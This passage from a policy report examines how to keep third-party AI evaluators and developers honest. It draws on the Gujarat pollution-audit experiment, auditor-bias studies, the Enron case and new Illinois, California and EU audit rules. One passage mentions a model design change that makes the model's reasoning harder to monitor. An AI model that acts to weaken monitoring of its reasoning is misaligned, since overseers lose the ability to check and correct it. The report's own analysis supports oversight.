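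A need-to-know rule mainly limits what a disloyal evaluator can see and therefore sell. It can also help identify one after a leak, because fewer people could have been responsible. For example, sharing a secret only with the embedded team, rather than with everyone at METR, would cut the number of suspects there from 35 to six. An investigator should also consider the developer's own employees who knew the secret, although a company may find it more convenient to suspect outsiders.

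The rule greatly weakens the evaluation, because evaluators can't request documents they don't know exist. A developer with something to hide could also decide that evaluators don't need to know about it. Charnock and colleagues propose instead that evaluators start with the same access as employees who do similar work, and receive anything else they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

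Technology can make some of this trust unnecessary for narrow tests. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. AVERI put its encrypted questions, and Google its encrypted model weights, into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose software both sides could approve beforehand. AVERI never saw the weights, and Google did not see the questions during the test. This prevents an evaluator from stealing the model and a developer from preparing for the test, but it can't replace interviews or a search through internal records.

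### Watching evaluators at work

Giving evaluators company hardware, such as the laptops Anthropic gave METR's team, keeps sensitive files on machines the developer controls. The developer can set them to block copying and report unusual downloads, which would expose an evaluator who tried to take many files at once. These controls would only hinder an evaluator who photographs the screen, and would not stop one who memorises what they read. The main drawback is that the developer could read the evaluators' notes and drafts on these machines and prepare a defence before they finish. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping their plans and drafts on their own systems, but the developer will then want a say in what they may copy to those systems.

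Supervising evaluators while they work is a stricter control. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams. An observer might catch an evaluator photographing a document or opening unrelated files, but couldn't stop them from later describing what they had seen to a rival. Supervision does the most harm in interviews, because few employees will criticise their managers in front of a colleague who may report back, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A workable compromise would be to supervise evaluators when they handle the most sensitive files and leave them alone with the people they interview.

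Access logs can expose an evaluator who reads far outside the assignment, though not one who reads permitted documents for a second client. METR feeds the logs from most of its own platforms into a system that looks for unauthorised access to data, so it doesn't rely only on the developer to notice misconduct. Logs can also help expose a dishonest developer if they record more than the evaluators' activity. A record of what evaluators requested, when the developer answered and what it refused would show whether it kept delaying on one subject. A record of deletions and edits might show that someone had removed or altered evidence before the visit. Logging takes little of the evaluators' time, but it reveals their line of inquiry to whoever reads the logs, so an outside custodian could hold the logs and release them only if a dispute arises.

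### Keeping secrets from the next client

Information barriers are particularly important for METR because it now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Without these barriers, a researcher could learn something at one company and use it at the other, perhaps unintentionally. METR says its confidentiality measures mainly address leaks in conversation and in its computer systems, but also reduce the danger from insiders. A software barrier can expose an employee who repeatedly tries to open another team's files, but it can't stop two colleagues from sharing information privately, only make it harder. It also can't protect against an organisation whose leaders want the information to cross, since they control the barrier.

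Strict separation would make it harder for METR to compare developers. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents inside companies. Someone who has seen all four companies' safeguards can recognise when one company's are unusually weak. Separate teams would need to agree on a scoring method beforehand and share only the scores, which would lose much of the detail.

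A cooling-off period can delay individual evaluators from taking a job with a rival after the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues list this among the possible protections for intellectual property. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

A cooling-off period does little to expose hidden objectives. It catches evaluators who openly break it, but an evaluator can observe it while secretly sending documents to a future employer. The period helps mainly by giving information time to go out of date. A release date is worthless after the release, but a good training method may stay valuable for longer, so a single waiting period won't suit every secret. Long periods would also discourage recruits in a field with few qualified people, and those who still accept might be the least experienced.

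Accidents complicate any search for a disloyal evaluator. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model later appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure because Meta didn't intend it, but whoever uploaded the files may well have acted on purpose. Marking each recipient's copy differently might make it possible to trace a leak, which can't be done from the file alone when all copies are identical. Outsiders can also steal from an honest evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

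### Redactions and what readers learn about them

The remaining controls address the developer's possible hidden purpose. A narrow redaction right lets the developer remove only the kinds of information, such as customer data, that the parties agreed on before anyone knew what the evaluators would find. Charnock and colleagues recommend combining this right with editorial control for the evaluator. A developer that asks to remove an embarrassing paragraph containing no protected information then reveals its motive, at least to the evaluator.

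The right hinders a developer that interprets a category too broadly, but doesn't stop it. Suppose an evaluator reports that a new design has made a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The developer could say that the whole passage reveals its architecture, and would be partly correct. The evaluator could replace the detail with a general statement that the developer can't reasonably object to, such as "a recent design change made monitoring less reliable". The report would then contain less evidence, so readers would have to take more on trust, but they would still learn the conclusion.

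Public notice of material redactions lets readers know when a developer has removed something important. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from redactions noted in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is most useful if evaluators must make one every time, because its absence is then suspicious. Readers would learn that a developer had suppressed something important, but not what it was or whether the reason was good. The requirement barely hinders the evaluation. Anthropic also lets METR publicly dispute a redaction, which gives readers a second opinion on whether it was justified.

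A redaction notice covers only what evaluators saw and then had to leave out. A developer could hide a problem more effectively by keeping the evidence from them, for example by refusing a document or approving only cautious employees for interviews. METR has therefore proposed that developers disclose limits on access as well as redactions. Apollo's reports on OpenAI are to list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. An evaluator could also report how often the developer refused its requests and on which subjects, so that readers could see a pattern without learning any secrets.

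## The Gujarat experiment: changing who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the controls on embedded evaluators, the developer still chooses its evaluator and can decline to invite it back. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the inspected company loses that power. The auditors measured factory pollution, which is easier to check than the safety of an AI model, so the researchers could count the false reports.

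### A market for passing reports

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the experiment hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit the plant in three seasons, sample its air and water emissions, and report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. On paper, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

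In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe how little this achieved. Before their experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told them that the audit reports were unreliable. Prices were also too low for many auditors to have taken all the samples they reported. Auditing a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

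### The new rules

The researchers worked with the regulator to study all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in two industrial regions. A lottery assigned 233 of them to new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor that the plant had to accept. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings. These back-checks were unannounced, typically took place about ten days after the audit, and covered the same pollutants at the same places.

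In the second year the researchers added a bonus for accuracy, which they measured by how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors or affecting their pay. This gave the researchers an independent measure of how false the ordinary reports were.

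### Readings just below the limit

The auditors' figures already looked suspicious. For suspended particulate matter, the fine dust and droplets in chimney gas, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of that limit (roughly 113 to 150 milligrams). An auditor who wants a plant to pass without attracting attention has good reason to report a number in that range.

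Such a cluster on the safe side of a threshold is called bunching, and it can have innocent causes. Plants might clean their emissions just enough to stay legal because further cleaning costs money, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could narrowly meet. In either case the true emissions would bunch too, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Another 59% exceeded the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings.

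The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor gains nothing by making a clean plant look dirtier, so this misreporting is hard to explain as a favour to the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just within the legal limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The auditors' stated job was to measure pollution, but many were selling passing results. Everyone knew about the practice, but it was still a hidden second objective because the regulator couldn't tell which reports were false.

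### Effects on reports and on pollution

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as compliant. The bunching shrank but did not disappear:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 73% | 19% |
| New rules | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore didn't come only from firms that were already more honest joining the scheme.

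About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit, which could have distorted the comparison if the missing plants were unusual. When the researchers adjusted for the known characteristics of these plants, the estimated fall in false compliance reports was 19 percentage points instead of 23.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollution combined. That description is a little generous, because nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

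The average also depended on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced the estimated effect from 0.21 to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on plants only slightly over the limit.

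### Four reforms at once

The experiment can't show how much each reform contributed, because every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they argue that some of them would fail on their own. Without checks, an auditor could take higher pay without auditing more honestly. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor get hired. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee did not cover the sampling would still have a reason to invent figures.

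Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus made reports more accurate. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell from season to season during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the other plants, when the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus's timing, and they also reassigned auditors at the same time.

The evidence on back-checks is more tentative. After the colleges had checked one of the plants an audit firm covered under the old rules, the firm reported more accurately at the other plants it audited under those rules. Its auditors may have realised that someone could now check their work at those plants too.

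The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. Gujarat's regulator nevertheless approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012, according to 3ie, which helped fund the study. J-PAL reports that since 2015 the regulator's software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed price. Officials have no say in who audits whom, which removes one opportunity for bribery. But J-PAL gives no figures on whether the reports have stayed accurate.

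### Bias without concealment

An auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false, but people with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe a slanted judgement. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to distinguish lying from sincere bias by paying people for accurate private judgements.

In one experiment, researchers put 112 volunteers into groups of four, each with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each side. Everyone read the same description of a company that was for sale. The advisers first advised their clients on the price. Each adviser then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if their valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's estimate of $14 million.

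An adviser who had knowingly exaggerated could now give an honest figure and collect the money. But the sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The researchers also varied how the advisers were paid, using a flat fee, a share of the client's gain or the chance of future business, but this made no significant difference to the private valuations.

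The advisers knew that their roles had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' advisers gave figures that averaged $4.2 million below the experts', but they thought their role had lowered their figures by only $0.13 million.

A second experiment with 112 people paid every adviser the same flat fee and varied whether advisers spent a few minutes getting acquainted with their clients or never met them. The sellers' advisers again gave higher private valuations, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million. Advisers who had never met their clients leaned towards them by $1.4 million on average, and those who had met them by $3.5 million, but with only 56 advisers this difference could be chance.

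Moore and colleagues also gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors. They asked half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second group 21%. The difference is modest, but the clients were imaginary and the consent form had told the auditors that the study was about bias.

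The private valuations are good evidence of sincere bias, with some limits. Three dollars is a small reward, and nobody faced punishment for a false report. The advisers had also just taken a public position and may have wanted to stay consistent with it. Because the study paid everyone for private accuracy, it shows that bias can survive such payment but not whether the payment reduced it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals can become compromised without noticing.

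Bonuses and penalties should therefore work better against people who know they are misreporting than against people who believe what they write. Taking the choice of auditor away from the client can help reduce both kinds of misreporting, but it doesn't remove friendships or shared beliefs.

An overseer of AI evaluators could adapt the private valuation by asking each member of an evaluation team to predict confidentially, for a reward, what a repeat of the team's tests would find. If the predictions were much worse for the developer than the published report, someone probably softened the report, and the overseer could ask who and why. Matching predictions wouldn't distinguish an honest team from a sincerely biased one, or from careful liars, who would make sure their predictions matched the report.

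### Repeating a safety judgement

AI tests are in one respect easier to repeat than pollution readings, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, whereas a factory's emissions keep changing. With that copy and the original prompts, a second team can rerun an automated test fairly cheaply. Without them, the comparison soon becomes unreliable, because audit findings may no longer apply once a system is updated, as *Data Patching* (2026) notes. Epoch's test of the released o3 was in effect a back-check of OpenAI's score, and its lower result was hard to interpret because so much had changed between the two tests.

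A judgement about safety is much harder to repeat than a pollution reading. To repeat METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research, a second team would need the same access to internal data and staff, and employees might remember what they told the first team. If the two teams disagreed, no instrument could show which was right.

This also makes an accuracy bonus risky. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges used the same technology to measure the same substances, so matching the back-check mostly meant being accurate. Two AI evaluators paid to agree on a matter of judgement might learn to predict each other's opinions, and an evaluator with an unusual but correct concern would lose money by reporting it.

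AI evaluators also produce fewer reports, so random back-checks are less likely to catch them. If each reading has a 20% chance of being checked, the chance of checking at least one of *n* false readings is 1 − 0.8^*n*. An audit team in Gujarat could take on up to 15 plants a year. If it falsified one reading at each, the colleges would check at least one of them about 96% of the time. If an AI evaluator slanted three reviews a year, the chance of checking at least one would be 49%, so an overseer would have to check a larger share of its work.

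Bunching just under a threshold would be hard to detect in AI evaluations because developers set their own thresholds, often in words, and nobody knows how honest results would be spread around them. A small number of reports isn't necessarily an obstacle. If honest readings fall just under a limit 19% of the time, as the particulate back-checks did, seven or more out of ten would do so by chance only about once in 1,600 tries. The method is more promising where one developer tests many successive models against the same numerical threshold.

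Having AI systems do the back-checks would make them cheaper, but two systems may miss the same faults. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an auditor built on the same underlying model as the system it audits is likely to share its blind spots. The same danger arises when two evaluators use one AI model to search a developer's records. If they miss a given fault with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, both miss it with probability

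*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

If each misses 20% of faults and the misses are independent, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%.

### Pooled money and random assignment

The same paper grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team in the same reporting line, and then a separate organisation paid by the company under audit. Most outside audits of algorithms are of this third kind, as is Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture. The highest grade is an auditor that has enforceable rights of access and is appointed and paid by someone other than the company.

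*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a way to move evaluators towards the top grade. Leading AI companies would each pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion a year would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays for a financial audit. Assessors would rotate after a set period and could report attempts to interfere through a protected channel.

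This would end a developer's power to hire a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one. But the assessors would have a reason to please the fund, whose money would come mainly from the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund with input from industry and civil society. They suggest that the developers' own Frontier Model Forum convene the founding members and provide the initial funding. If developers could influence who runs the fund or threaten to withhold their contributions, they could still collectively favour lenient assessors. Fixing contributions several years ahead would reduce that risk.

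The proposal would pay assessors centrally, as Gujarat did, but the fund would choose the assessor instead of assigning one by lottery. A lottery would be harder to manipulate, but it needs enough qualified candidates. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Brundage and colleagues point out that many AI experts hold shares in the leading developers. Using these experts without safeguards would create conflicts of interest, but excluding them all might leave too few auditors.

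India's national audit rules of August 2025 assign auditors to projects at random and bar anyone with family, financial or past consulting links to a project from auditing it, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. A similar rule for audits of leading AI developers would exclude many of the people who know most about their models.

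Suppose six organisations could assess a developer, but ties rule out three of them. The developer would know that its next evaluator will be one of the other three, and it could cultivate all of them. Those three would also back-check one another, so each would have a reason to be lenient, hoping for the same in return. Specialisation shrinks the pool further, because an organisation that tests for biological risks can't simply take over a cybersecurity review.

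Some of this is avoidable. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges that never audited the same class of plant, so they weren't competing with the firms they checked. Government institutes or university laboratories could do the back-checks in AI. An overseer could also choose at random which findings to repeat, even if only one organisation is qualified to do the original review. Where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year, which would suit embedded evaluators.

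Random assignment also requires some way to make developers accept the evaluator they are assigned. In Gujarat, plants that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity, yet about three in ten did not submit one. An AI developer in a voluntary scheme could leave if it disliked its evaluator, so random assignment would probably work only where the law makes audits mandatory.

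## Illinois, California and the EU: independence rules for AI auditors

A new Illinois law requires audits of large AI developers, but each developer still chooses and pays its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old rules. The law's definition of an independent auditor therefore matters a great deal. Financial auditing has the most developed definition, and the new AI rules in Illinois, California and the EU adopt only parts of it.

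### The rule for financial auditors

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, uses rule 17 CFR 210.2-01 to decide whether an accountant may audit a listed company. The rule, reprinted in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, requires auditors to be independent "both in fact and in appearance". Appearance matters because an accurate audit is of little use to investors who don't believe it. When the SEC amended the rule in 2020, it quoted the Supreme Court's remark about company accounts that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

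The general test is whether a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think the accountant capable of impartial judgement. METR's conflict policy, with its reasonable outsider, follows the same pattern. The rule then bans particular ties:

- **Financial:** the firm, the audit team and their spouses and dependants may not own a single share in the client.
- **Employment:** a member of the audit team must usually wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client. Someone who moves from the client to the auditor may not influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the client.
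- **Business:** the auditor may not have a joint venture or similar direct business relationship with the client, or with its directors or influential shareholders.

The rule also bars auditors from charging fees that depend on the result and from doing many kinds of consulting for audit clients. A company whose auditor fails these tests may have to pay for a new audit, so it has its own reason to check.

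Even this rule depends on what people declare. In 2016 the accounting firm EY paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audit partners. One had become close friends with a client's finance chief, and the other was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accountant. EY had asked its audit teams about family, job and financial ties to clients, but not about close friendships or romances.

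### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing in 2000 and $27 million for other work.

Enron had published those figures because the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* (2000) had just made companies disclose such fees. The conflict of interest was therefore public months before the collapse, but disclosure did not prevent it.

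In February 2001, Andersen's partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and whether the size of its fees would appear to threaten their independence. According to a summary of the meeting, the fees might reach $100 million a year. The partners kept Enron as a client. The next month, Andersen took Carl Bass, an internal specialist who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him.

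Bass's removal is better evidence of Enron's influence over Andersen than the fees, because it shows that an unhappy client could change who checked its accounts. An inspector who had asked Andersen for a list of staff removed at a client's request might have discovered the removal before Enron failed. An overseer could ask AI evaluators for the same list.

Andersen's staff later destroyed many Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but Andersen had already lost its audit business. The destruction of the documents also made it harder to tell how far the partners had knowingly misled others and how far they had misled themselves.

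In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned more kinds of consulting for audit clients, introduced the one-year wait and required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work.

Research only partly supports these reforms. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought more consulting from their auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that auditors who sold a client more consulting were no less willing to warn that the client might fail.

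Rotating audit partners within the same firm seems to help. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found that auditors in China made more corrections to clients' accounts in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. Changing the whole firm costs more, because the new firm has to learn the client's business. AI evaluators would have the same difficulty, and there are far fewer of them to rotate.

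### Illinois: a ban on financial interests

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have, with their affiliates, annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, an auditor must check each year whether these developers comply with the Act's safety requirements, which include following their own published safety framework.

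Under the Act, a developer may not hire an auditor if either of them has a "financial interest" in the other, and it may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result of the audit. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares clearly count, but a court might have to decide whether a joint business such as Accenture's with Anthropic does. The Act has no cooling-off period and no separate ban on auditors selling advice to the developer.

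The audit report must name the people who worked on the audit, list their conflicts of interest and describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. Most of the evaluation reports in the Audit Cards study disclosed much less. But the list covers only these individuals' conflicts, so the firm need not reveal its other big clients.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, but may redact trade secrets and certain other sensitive information. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general receive the redacted copy, but neither is required to check the declarations. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, $3 million is 0.006% of that revenue.

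These penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that lied about its conflicts of interest would face none under this Act, although ordinary fraud law might apply. The attorney general could perhaps argue that a developer had published a non-compliant report, but that would punish a developer the auditor may have deceived. The Act also protects whistleblowers at the developer but not at the audit firm, whose employees are most likely to know about a hidden client.

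The trade association NetChoice argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that no recognised standards or certified auditors exist for such audits. This is a serious practical objection, and people who want more independent evaluation also acknowledge the gap. The Act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has yet to agree on any.

### California: a register and a voluntary title

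California took a different approach with two laws that its governor approved on 9 September 2026. One of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with state law must register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law does not require developers to commission audits, and it would not cover most of the voluntary evaluations in the earlier cases.

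AB 1405 defines independence more broadly than Illinois does. An auditor must decline the work if it has any financial, business, employment or other tie that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. It may not audit its own work or assign anyone who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The rules for people moving from the auditor to the developer are weaker. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the developer while they are auditing it, which would rule out the mid-evaluation job offer in Bak-Coleman's invented example. But they could accept the job the day after the audit ends. Earlier drafts required a 12-month wait, but the legislature dropped it.

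Registration under AB 1405 reveals little about an auditor's conflicts of interest. An auditor must provide its business name, certifications, procedures and a description of its services in no more than 500 words, but no information about its owners, clients or funders. Its audit report goes to the developer and must include a signed statement that the audit followed the law. AB 1405 does not require a list of the auditors' conflicts.

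The agency may investigate reports of misconduct, and AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who make them. An auditor that makes a false statement could lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency could refer the case to the attorney general. The law sets no fine. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and their licensing board investigates complaints against them.

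The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary title, "independent verification organisation". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) explains that an applicant must demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods" to the same state agency. Organisations that want the title must obtain it by 2028. Developers don't have to hire an organisation that holds it.

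An earlier version of SB 813 would have set up a commission to write standards for AI audits, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Under the enacted law, the agency designates organisations and can examine an auditor's independence before the auditor starts work. However, a general designation can't establish whether an auditor is independent of a particular developer. For example, an organisation with no ties to Google when it applies might acquire some a year later.

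### The EU code and the federal bill

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign the code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test these models, unless a model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

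The EU also makes an exception for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Illinois has no such exception, so a developer there that finds no suitable auditor breaks the law. The EU's approach is more realistic while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept.

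To qualify, evaluators need relevant expertise, good information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. None of these criteria covers an evaluator's shareholdings, other clients or former jobs, so only the requirement to be "independent" excludes an evaluator with a conflict of interest. The developer must justify its choice of evaluator to the European Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information.

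Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can also fine them for giving misleading answers to a formal request for information. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. As in Illinois, the evaluator faces no such fine.

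In the US Congress, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce licenses. The bill was introduced in July 2026, and Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as not enacted as of October. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current term ends. If it passes, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of the state's own audit, provided the federal requirements are at least as strict.

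### One auditor under every rule

Suppose a firm called Larkspur wants to audit a developer's safety framework. Larkspur earns 30% of its revenue from the developer's cloud provider, which also owns 10% of the developer. It also employs the developer's former safety lead, who wrote much of the framework and left the developer eight months ago, and wants to put them on the audit team.

| Rule | 30% of revenue from the cloud company | Former safety lead on the team |
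|---|---|---|
| SEC rule, as a benchmark | Might fail the general test | Barred for any period in which the lead worked for the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably allowed | Allowed if the report lists the conflict |
| California AB 1405 | Barred if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Barred for four more months |
| California SB 813 | Depends on what the agency accepts as independence | Depends on what the agency accepts as independence |
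| EU code | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The cloud company's money is a serious problem because the company would lose on both its shares and its sales if an unfavorable audit hurt the developer. Larkspur would know this without being told. The international ethics code for accountants requires safeguards when a single listed audit client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years, but that limit would not apply here because the cloud company isn't the audit client.

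Illinois has the clearest gap because its ban covers only financial interests between the auditor and the developer, and the cloud company is neither. Readers of the published report could be told, truthfully, that nobody on the audit team had a financial conflict, and still not learn about the 30%.

From 2027, a privately held developer in Illinois must tell the emergency management agency who owns 5% or more of it, so the cloud company would be on that list. If auditors also had to report every client that supplied more than 5% of their revenue, an official could compare the two lists and find the tie in minutes. Once a developer's shares trade publicly, the Act requires it to disclose only owners of at least 50%, so the cloud company would drop off the list.

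AB 1405's broad wording could cover the cloud revenue, but Larkspur would be the first to judge whether the money impairs its independence, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it doesn't. California would then have to rely on a complaint, probably from an employee, because the register does not list Larkspur's clients.

The former safety lead could join the audit in four months under AB 1405, even if the developer still used the framework the lead had written. The law forbids an auditor from evaluating its own work, but Larkspur could argue that the lead wrote the framework as the developer's employee, so it isn't Larkspur's work. An official could reply that the lead still has an interest in defending the framework. A better rule would bar people from auditing anything they helped to create, however long ago they left the developer.

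A federal licence or SB 813's title would let officials ask about both ties in advance, but they would need to ask again for each new client. The EU's AI Office could ask the developer to justify hiring Larkspur, although the developer may not know who Larkspur's other clients are.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of independence that would help here. It requires freedom from undue influence by the developer and by whoever provides the evaluation's infrastructure, such as computing power. In the paper's study of twelve African evaluation projects, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. Those projects were very different from a commercial audit, but the same dependence would arise if Larkspur ran its tests on the cloud company's computers.

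### Political and ideological conflicts

None of these rules requires auditors to disclose their views on AI. An evaluator who believes AI may soon kill everyone and one who considers that concern a distraction could examine the same model and worry about different things. Either could reach a slanted conclusion without having a financial tie.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share friends, career histories and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. They call these ties political and ideological conflicts of interest, and cite a warning that they could produce a "monoculture". A second team from the same pool, asked to check the first team's work, might then repeat its mistake.

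The paper makes a plausible case but does not measure how much ideology changes evaluators' findings. Its authors work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, and they argue that evaluators should study everyday harms as well as catastrophic risks, and serve the businesses that use AI as well as the companies that build the most advanced models. Their position is reasonable and openly stated, but adopting it would also create more work for evaluators like them. A fair test of ideological bias would have to include them as well as evaluators who fear a catastrophe.

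An evaluator has a hidden second objective if they agree to assess a model impartially while secretly intending to get it banned or approved. Holding strong views is not enough. A declaration form would rarely reveal such an intention. Public records of political donations and past statements might show someone's views, but most people who work on AI safety have opinions about it, and excluding them all would leave hardly anyone qualified. A state that demanded to know evaluators' politics could also abuse the answers.

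Examining how evaluators handle evidence is therefore more practical. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write down their questions, methods and evidence requirements before testing begins, and record and justify any later change. An evaluator who switched to a harsher measure after the model passed the original one would have to explain why. The proposal works less well in open-ended investigations, where good evaluators often change direction because they find something unexpected.

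Kalkar and colleagues also suggest testing evaluators with simulated cases hidden among their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. For example, an overseer could give an evaluator 40 cases, 20 of them with a planted safety flaw. An evaluator who misses two flaws and raises two false alarms does not obviously lean either way. One who finds all 20 flaws but raises eight false alarms leans towards alarm, and one who misses eight flaws but raises no false alarms leans towards leniency. The overseer would know which way the evaluator errs, but not whether the cause was ideology, money or ordinary caution.

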